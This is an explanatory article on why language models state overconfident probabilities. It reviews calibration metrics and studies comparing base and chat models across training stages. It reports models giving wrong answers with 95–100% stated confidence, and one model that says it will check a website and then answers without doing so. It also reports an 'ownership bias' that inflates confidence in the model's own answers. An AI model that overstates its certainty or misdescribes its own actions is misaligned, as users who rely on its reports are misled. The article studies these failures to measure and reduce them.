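# Why language models state confident numerical probabilities, and whether preference training rewards it

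## What a stated probability is and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one short piece at a time. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it usually replies with a number, very often a high one such as 90% or 95%. A probability that a model writes in its output is a stated probability. When it concerns the model's own answer, it is a stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence". These numbers are often well above the share of answers that the model gets right. One popular explanation is preference training, the stage at which developers train a model on judgments of which of two answers is better. If people prefer confident answers, this training would reward confident numbers.

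In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The model wrote that it would look for the winner on the society's website, then named Lisa Levin without searching and gave its confidence as 0.95. The researchers had formatted their request like a chat, but this version of Qwen was a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, so preference training did not directly produce the 0.95. A second copy, which they had trained further with rewards for correct answers, named Laurence C. Smith and gave its confidence as 100.

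### The number is text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, the network assigns each possible next token a probability, called a token probability. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose a model has just written "Confidence: 0." and the network gives the token "95" a probability of 0.4, "9" a probability of 0.3, and every other token a lower one. A program that always takes the most likely token will write "95". The 0.4 is a token probability, while the resulting 0.95 is a stated probability, which the model generates the same way as any other text, including the name Lisa Levin. Sometimes researchers write the start of the sentence that states the probability. To get a number from the copy with the extra training, Damani and colleagues appended a sentence beginning "My verbalized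 confidence in my answer" to its output and let the model finish it.

Token probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the network's probability for answer B. Open questions are harder because each wording of an answer has its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording may have a low probability even if the model would almost never name another city. To avoid depending on the wording, one method, described by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, appends "True" to the answer and uses the probability of that token. Another samples many answers, groups them by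 meaning and uses the share of the largest group. Other measures include the likelihood of the whole answer, with or without a correction for its length (*Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026). "The model's confidence" can therefore mean different quantities in different papers.

Text prediction pushes token probabilities towards real frequencies. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If a base model puts 70% on its top answer across a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should find such an easy improvement, and they prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. Their argument assumes that real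 training finds all the easy improvements, which is a fairly weak assumption.

This argument does not apply to a probability the model writes out. For that number, the loss depends on how well the network predicted the figure a writer put down. The model learns to write "95" just as well from a forum post whose author is "95% sure" and wrong as from one whose author is right. Copying well-calibrated people would not solve the problem either, since a model's strengths differ from theirs. Lin and colleagues noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse on products such as 2 × 3 × 7. Ni et al. (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, suggest that a model writing its confidence may have no access to the probability distribution of its own answer. Only experiments on the network's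 internals can settle that conjecture, but even if it is wrong, text prediction does not force the two kinds of probability to agree.

### Too high, too exact, or unhedged

People who object to a "95%" may be objecting to different things.

The stated probability may be too high, which is called overconfidence, but a single wrong answer isn't enough to establish this. A model that is right 95 times out of 100 when it writes 95% is still wrong five times, and the Jerlov Award answer could have been one of those five. Establishing overconfidence requires comparing the stated probabilities with the rate of correct answers over many questions.

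The number may also be more exact than the evidence allows. Writing 87.35% implies an ability to distinguish that chance from 87.36%, which nobody can do for a question about who won an oceanography prize. Often the prompt specifies the number of digits. A prompt in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) requires "two-decimal precision" on a scale from 0 to 1, and one in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) prescribes the format "xx.xx%". A model that follows the second instruction gives two decimals of a percentage point even when its evidence doesn't support them. A number can be too exact without being much too high. If 87% of such answers are right, then 87.35% is off by only 0.35 percentage points.

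Hedging, the use of expressions such as "I think" or "perhaps", is separate from the stated probability. "The winner was Lisa Levin, 95%" contains no hedges and "I think it was Lisa Levin, maybe 95%" contains two, but both give the same number. A bare "55%" conveys considerable doubt without any hedge. In the argument about preference training, then, evidence that people prefer answers with fewer hedges is not by itself evidence that they prefer higher numbers.

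### Scoring a collection of answers

A set of stated probabilities is calibrated when they match frequencies: of the answers given 80%, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. As a formula, for every value p,

Pr(answer is right, given that the stated probability is p) = p.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, commonly ten groups each ten percentage points wide. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

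ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the number of answers altogether, and the sum runs over the groups.

For example, a model might answer 200 questions, stating 90% on 100 of them and 60% on the other 100, and get 60 right in each group. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, a model whose stated probabilities are too low could also have an ECE of 0.15. Calling a model overconfident therefore also requires checking the direction of the error. Here average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 60%, so all of the error comes from stating probabilities that are too high.

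The Brier score takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome for each answer, with a right answer coded 1 and a wrong one 0, and averages these differences. Lower is better. The 0.95 for Lisa Levin scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and the 100 for Laurence C. Smith scores 1, the worst possible. In the example of 200 answers, the average is 0.33 for those given 90% and 0.24 for those given 60%, or 0.285 overall.

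Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither figure shows directly. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The model in the example scores exactly 0.5 because its answers at 90% were right no more often than its answers at 60%.

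Now compare it with two other models that also get 120 of 200 right.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 100 answers (60 right), 60% on 100 (60 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 200 answers (120 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 100 answers (90 right), 30% on 100 (30 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The model that writes 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and useless: its number gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check. Weather forecasters have the same problem. A forecast that repeats the local frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) puts it, more refined predictions let people fit their decisions to what they care about. The missing quality goes by the name of sharpness, or refinement. The Brier score takes account of it, and *Minimum-Risk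 Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the decomposition:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + miscalibration.

The variance of the outcomes depends only on how often the model is right, and at 60% accuracy it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Sharpness is the variance of the true success rates across the model's confidence levels. In the bottom row, those rates are 90% and 30%, so sharpness is 0.09. Miscalibration is zero, so the score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. In the top row, both rates are 60%, so sharpness is zero. Miscalibration is 0.045, so the score is 0.24 + 0.045 = 0.285.

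ECE has a related weakness on small samples. Suppose a model gives 70% to ten answers, and each does have a 70% chance of being right. By chance, six or eight of them may be right, and ECE then records a gap of 0.10 for that group. A model that uses many different probabilities splits its answers into many small groups with chance gaps like this one, whereas giving every answer the same probability puts them all in one large group, where most of the chance variation cancels out. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate can therefore earn a lower calibration error than reporting the true probabilities, and the other calibration measures in use before that paper had the same flaw.

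ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers do not always score the same thing. Most score the model's confidence in the answer it chose. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) instead ask the model about each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in turn. Three quarters of those options are wrong, so a model that routinely states high probabilities gets a much higher ECE than it would if only its chosen answers were scored.

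### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a model's answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time. Which number should it write to get the best score? That depends on the score. Under a proper scoring rule, the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. If S(q, a) is the penalty for stating q when the outcome is a, and the outcome is 1 with probability p, the rule is proper when

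E[S(p, a)] ≤ E[S(q, a)] for every q.

The Brier penalty (q − a)² is lowest on average when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the model controls only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The penalty does little to discourage false exactness, since stating 87.35% when the true figure is 87% adds only about 0.00001.

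Without the squaring, the Brier score would not be proper. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 when stated at 60% and 0.40 when stated at 100%, so training would favour stating 100%. A reward can therefore favour numbers closer to the outcome in each case and still teach overconfidence. The logarithmic score, −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is proper like the Brier score, but its penalty for a wrong answer at 100% is infinite. ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

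### What each stage of training checks

Training begins with text prediction, which produces the base model. The loss at this stage is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, applied to the probability the model gives the next token of the text. Where the text has "95%", the loss is lower the more probability the model gives to "95%", whether or not the claim it describes is true.

Post-training, which is all the training after the base model, usually starts with imitation. Developers collect example answers and train the model on them with the same loss as before. The model learns whatever confidence the examples contain. Imitation can teach accurate percentages if the percentages in the examples come from measured accuracy. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by measuring how often it was right on each type of arithmetic problem and using that percentage as the confidence to imitate.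 Developers who write examples simply to show good answers don't make this measurement.

Preference training follows. A person, or another model standing in for one, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. In the most common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score R. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard loss for one pair:

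loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen answer) − R(x, rejected answer)).

Here x is the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is about 0.31; if the scores are reversed, it is about 1.31. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model itself. Its score for an answer is how much more probable the answer has become since this training began.

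The reward model's loss uses only the rater's choice between two answers and the model's score for each, so it never compares a stated percentage with an outcome. Raters may prefer correct answers, but that preference applies to the answer as a whole. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that include one. How a reward model scores an answer containing "95%" is therefore a side effect of what it learned from other text, and experiments have found that reward models tend to favor high stated confidence.

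Better data of the same kind would not be enough. Even if raters knew the truth and always picked whichever of two percentages was closer to it, the higher percentage would win 60% of the comparisons on answers that are right 60% of the time. A reward model that could not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones in this group would learn to score the higher percentage above the lower one every time. The language model's stated probabilities would then rise towards 100%, as they would under the distance penalty.

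The last stage, which many recent models go through, is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the earlier stages, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, but it ignores the stated probability, so a right answer gets 1 whether the model adds "100%" or "10%". When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen this way, the required format had no place for a confidence, and they asked for one only after training, so no reward had ever acted on the 100 that came with "Laurence C. Smith". They also trained a version whose reward subtracts the Brier score of a stated confidence, and they prove that an honest percentage gets the highest reward under this rule.

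## GPT-4 and later models compared before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, March 2023). The plots compare the base model with the post-trained chat model on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. OpenAI grouped the token probabilities of these letters by size and plotted the share of letters in each group that were correct. For the base model, the shares closely matched the probabilities, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

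On the multiple-choice exams in the same report, the base and chat models scored equally well on average, but post-training had changed how the network divided its probability among the answer letters. Neither plot shows probabilities that the model stated, because nobody asked GPT-4 for a percentage.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already found good calibration in base models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on questions with lettered options. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the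 above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on a model that had gone through RLHF. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but the researchers largely repaired them with one adjustment, a change of temperature. This replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the options. Temperatures above 1 pull the probabilities closer together. At the researchers' value of 2.5, a split of 97% to 3% between two options becomes roughly 80% to 20%. The adjustment never changes which option is likeliest, and the same value worked on three different tests. So RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme in a fairly regular way, and most of the information in them had survived. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature could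 not undo.

### The likeliest answer, every time

In an online discussion of the GPT-4 report, one reader assumed that OpenAI had asked the model how confident it was, and that the chat version gave exaggerated figures to earn a higher reward. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, replied that the report's plots almost certainly showed token probabilities. He also thought the change in these probabilities was unsurprising, because if "yes" has an 80% chance of being the right answer to a question, a user wants the model to say "yes" every time, rather than in four out of five conversations.

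A short calculation shows how a reward for correct answers produces this. If the model says "yes" with probability q and gets 1 for a right answer, its average reward is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which is highest at q = 1. With text prediction, by contrast, the loss is lowest at q = 0.8 if 80% of the training texts continue with "yes". After training on rewards, then, the token probability of "yes" describes how often the model will say "yes". It need not match the chance that "yes" is right, even if the network still holds that information somewhere.

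GPT-4's figures are roughly what this account predicts. OpenAI reported 86.4% accuracy on MMLU. If a model with that accuracy put all its probability on one letter every time, the quarter of letters at 100% would be right 86.4% of the time, and the three quarters at 0% would be right about 4.5% of the time. Averaging the gaps between probability and accuracy, weighted by those shares, gives an ECE of 0.068, close to the 0.074 in OpenAI's plot. The comparison is approximate because the plot covers only part of MMLU, and accuracy on that part may have been different.

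Another participant replied that Christiano's account did not explain why, after post-training, the groups between 10% and 40% were much better calibrated than those between 60% and 90%. This is a fair objection about the curve's shape, but the middle groups may have held few letters if most had probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The objection means that the GPT-4 plots aren't evidence about stated probabilities, but it doesn't show that post-training leaves stated probabilities unchanged. Christiano doubted that RLHF amounts to a proper scoring rule, even for a model that must quantify its uncertainty, because a learned reward function is poor at fine quantitative trade-offs. He guessed that if the models were asked for percentages, the chat model would do about as well as the base model, and the answers would be much worse than the base model's token probabilities.

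### Six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran that comparison in June 2026 and also repeated OpenAI's. They gave MMLU questions to six open models whose developers had released both base and chat versions: two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which labels the user's text and the assistant's. Earlier comparisons had used the template only for the chat model, so the template might have caused the difference between the base and chat models. The researchers therefore tested each chat model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the template.

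They measured token probabilities first. To get stated percentages, they inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that answer, from 0% to 100%. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Token probability: base | Chat version, plain prompt | Chat version, template | Stated percentage: base | Chat version, plain prompt | Chat version, template |
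|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

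Measured by token probabilities, every chat version was worse calibrated than its base model, even though accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Post-training raised the average ECE by 0.13 and the template added another 0.03, so the template explains only a small part of the old result. The effect of post-training varied widely between models. On the plain prompt, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.38 for Gemma 3 4B.

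These values aren't comparable with GPT-4's 0.074. The researchers say their ECE covers all four letters, as OpenAI's plots did, but the figures appear to cover only the chosen letter. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right and had a reported ECE of 0.42. If it had put all its probability on one letter each time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the chosen letters and 0.21 over all four.

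For the argument about preference training, the most important figure in the table is probably the base models' 0.39, because these models have had no preference training and their stated percentages were already far less accurate than their token probabilities. Christiano was right about that, but his guess that the chat versions would do about as well as the base models was too optimistic. The ECE went up in all six pairs and averaged 0.61 with the template. The base models also did better with two other ways of asking. When the models had to choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the average ECE was 0.34 for the base versions and 0.50 for the chat versions with the template. When the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and used the token probability of "true", the averages were 0.10 and 0.29.

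In this test the model rates all four options for each question, and only 25% of the options are right. A model that wrote 95% for every option would have an ECE of 0.70. If it wrote 95% for answers that it had chosen itself and got right 80% of the time, its ECE would be 0.15. So an ECE of 0.61 on this test doesn't mean that a chat model overstates its confidence in its usual answers by 61 points. The ratings were still too high overall, because the four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, since exactly one option is right. With the template, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the way of asking.

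The percentages also differ slightly from what a user would see, because the researchers compared the probabilities of all the completions from "0%" to "100%" instead of letting the model write freely. They also subtracted each completion's log probability in a prompt without the question from its log probability with the question. They meant this to correct for a bias towards short labels, but it also lowers the score of any number that the model writes out of habit.

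### Answers in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just written it, or in the user's message. Across the six chat models, the stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. They call this "ownership bias" and also found it in GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, where the gap was 11 points.

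Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would instead produce higher ratings for the user's answers. The researchers suggest that an answer's presence in the assistant's turn is evidence that the answer was likely, because a model usually writes the answer it gives the highest probability. In this experiment, that inference was wrong for many of the answers, because the researchers had put all four options into the assistant's turn, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

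The two prompts also differ in wording. One asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct and the other asks about "the answer", so some of the gap could come from the word "your".

Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the average ECE for stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, not far above the base models' 0.39. The researchers recommend this as a remedy that needs no retraining. But most of the options on this test are wrong, so anything that lowers all the ratings will lower the ECE, and the ratings still didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. Tests in which the model rated a single free-form answer are better evidence for the remedy. In those tests, it reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.08 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.15 on MMLU questions asked without the options. It barely helped the larger Qwen and Gemma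 models on GSM8K.

A chat model states lower probabilities when someone else appears to have given the answer. This matters for the question of training because a base model has no assistant's turn, so part of the difference between base and chat models in ordinary use comes from how the conversation is laid out.

### Which stage does the damage

Three sets of experiments compare kinds of training directly, all with token probabilities or the frequencies of sampled answers.

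Nakkiran and colleagues compared three public versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the same model after imitation of example answers, and a version trained with both imitation and DPO. They measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. The base and imitation models were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This is expected from the losses, since imitation keeps the proper scoring rule of text prediction and DPO does not.

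Christiano's argument also predicts this. If preference training teaches a model to give its best answer every time, its samples will all agree, even on questions where that answer is only 60% likely to be right. The experiment links the loss of calibration to preference training for this model family, but it measures confidence by how often the model repeats an answer.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of the chat version of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data. They trained one to imitate correct answers, one with DPO on pairs of answers, and one with GRPO using right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the chosen label's token probability divided by the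 total for all the labels. On open questions, they asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that imitation produces calibrated confidence and that DPO and reinforcement learning produce overconfidence. The claim about DPO and reinforcement learning goes further than their measurements, because expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly under both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy. If a model's confidence stays near 100% while it gets more answers right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks.

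Their detailed figures support this reading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they sorted the released model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine groups, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. The figures after GRPO and DPO were similar. After imitation, the lowest group had an average confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 58%, and confidence rose gradually from there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the released model gave its least confident tenth of answers a probability of almost zero, but 16.5% of them were right. Its probabilities were therefore too extreme at both ends, which a higher temperature corrects.

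The experiment shows that neither method repaired a model that was already miscalibrated. Testing whether they cause miscalibration would have required starting with a well-calibrated model. The DPO results are also weak evidence about human preferences, because no rater compared the answers. The preferred answers were the correct ones, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text.

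Similarly, the good result for imitation, an ECE of 0.034, doesn't show that imitating ordinary example conversations preserves calibration. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the true reply, for both right and wrong answers, so the model was imitating measured correctness. Ordinary example conversations don't contain this information. Lin and colleagues had done something comparable with GPT-3's percentages.

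### A letter that follows from the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, explains why extreme probabilities are so hard to remove from a model that reasons before it answers. The researchers used three small Qwen3 models on commonsense questions and on classifying messages as safe or unsafe. They measured the token probability of the final decision, such as "B" or "Safe". They use "base" for the models before the study's own training, but these models had already been through post-training and were also overconfident.

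Rewarding models according to whether their answers were right or wrong improved accuracy but left them about as overconfident as before. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.30 to 0.24 as its accuracy rose from 67% to 74%. Imitation training lowered the ECE to 0.07, with a much smaller gain in accuracy.

To see why the rewards had so little effect on confidence, the researchers sampled 64 answers to every training question before this training began. Between 95% and almost 100% of the decisions, depending on the model and the task, had a token probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the better outputs among those a model already produces. These models produced hardly any outputs with a moderate probability on the decision, so training had few to reinforce, even if the reward had favored them.

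To test what the decision token depends on, the researchers next replaced the model's reasoning about a question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the decision that the inserted reasoning supported, again with a probability near 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends in favor of "B", then "B" is almost certain to come next, even if it was doubtful that the reasoning would reach that conclusion.

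On this account, a probability of 0.99 for "B" is quite accurate as a prediction of the next token but a poor estimate of whether B is right. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model produces before it answers. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise predict good calibration in base models only for answers given without written reasoning. A plot like OpenAI's would therefore mean something different for a current reasoning model if the researcher measured the letter's probability at the end of the reasoning.

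The Amazon comparison between methods is also weaker because the models trained by imitation gave their decision immediately, while those trained with rewards reasoned first. The probability of an immediate decision token has to reflect the model's uncertainty about the question, but it doesn't have to when the token follows reasoning. Some of the advantage of imitation may therefore come from leaving out the reasoning.

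The researchers lowered confidence by training the decision token directly. When the model was wrong, they pushed that token's probabilities towards an even split among the options. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, this reduced the ECE from 0.24 to 0.16 without loss of accuracy. They also argue that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards would make even a calibrated decision token overconfident, since every success raises its probability further. They did not test this on a calibrated model.

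### What a "chat version" contains

The comparisons between base and chat versions show that post-training makes token probabilities more extreme and, in the six pairs on MMLU, makes stated percentages less accurate. They don't show whether preference training causes the second effect, because chat versions have usually also been trained by imitation, and often with right-or-wrong rewards. Llama, Qwen and Gemma were each trained with a different mixture of these methods, which may be why the increases in the table differ so much, but these comparisons can't test that.

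Summaries of this research tend not to separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) attributes the harm to calibration to "instruction tuning and RLHF" and cites the GPT-4 report. OpenAI's plots compare the model only before and after all post-training, so they provide no evidence about either stage separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Zhu and others (2023), who identify instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. If they are right, a chat model could acquire part of its overconfidence before preference training begins.

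The experiments that do separate the training stages never asked for a percentage. The Mistral comparison isolates DPO but measures how often a model repeats its answer, and the two Qwen studies use token probabilities from models that were miscalibrated from the start. Right-or-wrong rewards may affect a written percentage differently from the probability a model assigns to an answer letter. The informative test of preference training compares one model's stated confidence immediately before and after that stage. Leng and colleagues tested PPO this way, using a model that had already learned by imitation.

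## Asking chat models how sure they are

To compare a model's stated confidence before and after a stage of training, researchers have to prompt it for a number, and the number depends on the prompt. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state percentages based on its own measured accuracy, and these stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic problems. GPT-3 was a base model, so a language model can learn to state useful percentages without preference training. Chat models give a percentage when asked, and in 2023 researchers began to check how good these numbers were without special training in stating confidence.

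### The prompt changes the number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models: GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the largest Llama 2. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and 817 from TruthfulQA.

With their simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was correct in a single reply. They also asked for the answer first and the probability in a second turn, with or without written reasoning before the answer. With another prompt, they asked for two or four guesses, each with its own probability, and kept the one the model rated most probable. They also had the model choose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted these phrases into numbers using either a survey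 of what 123 people took such phrases to mean or the model's measured accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions.

The comparison was with the model's own probability for its answer. Many of the companies did not offer token probabilities, so this was estimated by drawing ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-3.5.

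| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Percentage in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Percentages for two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Percentages for four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Percentage in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Second turn, after written reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
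| Phrase, converted with the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted with measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

The researchers set the probability for each phrase in the bottom row from the model's measured accuracy. If GPT-3.5 was right on 70% of the answers it called "almost certain", they counted the phrase as 70%. The low errors in that row are therefore not evidence that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

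Among the other methods, asking for four guesses helped most on the two harder tests. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The method may also help for a simpler reason. The four probabilities appear together in one reply, so a model that gives Lisa Levin 95% has only 5% left for three other oceanographers. When a prompt asks about each option separately, nothing in the text keeps the total to 100%. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, such separate ratings added up to about 200% or more.

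Listing several guesses does more to lower the stated probabilities than to make them more informative. Tian and colleagues also used the known answers to fit a temperature to each method's probabilities, which corrects a general tendency to be too high. On SciQ, this cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.084 for a single guess and from 0.065 to 0.051 for four, so most of the advantage of listing four guesses disappeared. The adjusted Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.214 and 0.209.

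Asking for a single guess in one turn and its percentage in a second, rather than both together, made the expected calibration error (ECE) worse on all three tests. The reason is unclear, but differences in accuracy may have contributed, since each method produced its own answers.

### Better than a poor baseline

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often halving the expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4, the size of the improvement depended heavily on the prompt. With one guess in a single reply, stated confidence reduced the ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.219 to 0.201 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA. With four guesses, the ECE fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Claude 1 did slightly worse on SciQ and TruthfulQA with a single stated percentage than with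 sampling.

The sampled baseline was also easy to beat. If post-training teaches a model to give its best answer every time, as Christiano argued, ten samples will often agree on a wrong answer, and the baseline will put the model's confidence at 100%. A stated confidence of 90% is then closer to the model's actual accuracy, even if the model is right only half the time.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues studied stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), though this comparison was not their main question. They tested different prompts and different ways of sampling and combining several answers. Stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve with more capable models. Both papers can be right, although people sometimes cite them for opposite conclusions. GPT-4's ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is better than 0.445 but still very poor. Tian and colleagues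 describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, and if they did square the gaps, 0.350 corresponds to gaps even larger than 35 percentage points.

In the six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the chat versions' token probabilities were much better calibrated than their stated percentages, which conflicts more seriously with Tian and colleagues' results. But Tian and colleagues scored only the answer a model had chosen, so high percentages were penalized less than in a test where most of the rated options are wrong. The models also differed, and Tian and colleagues found that the benefit of using stated confidence was least consistent in Llama 2, the only open model they tried. So there is no general answer to whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated in chat models.

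### Accuracy beside the error

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On SciQ and SAT reading questions, they did well and were consistently underconfident, apart from the smallest Llama.

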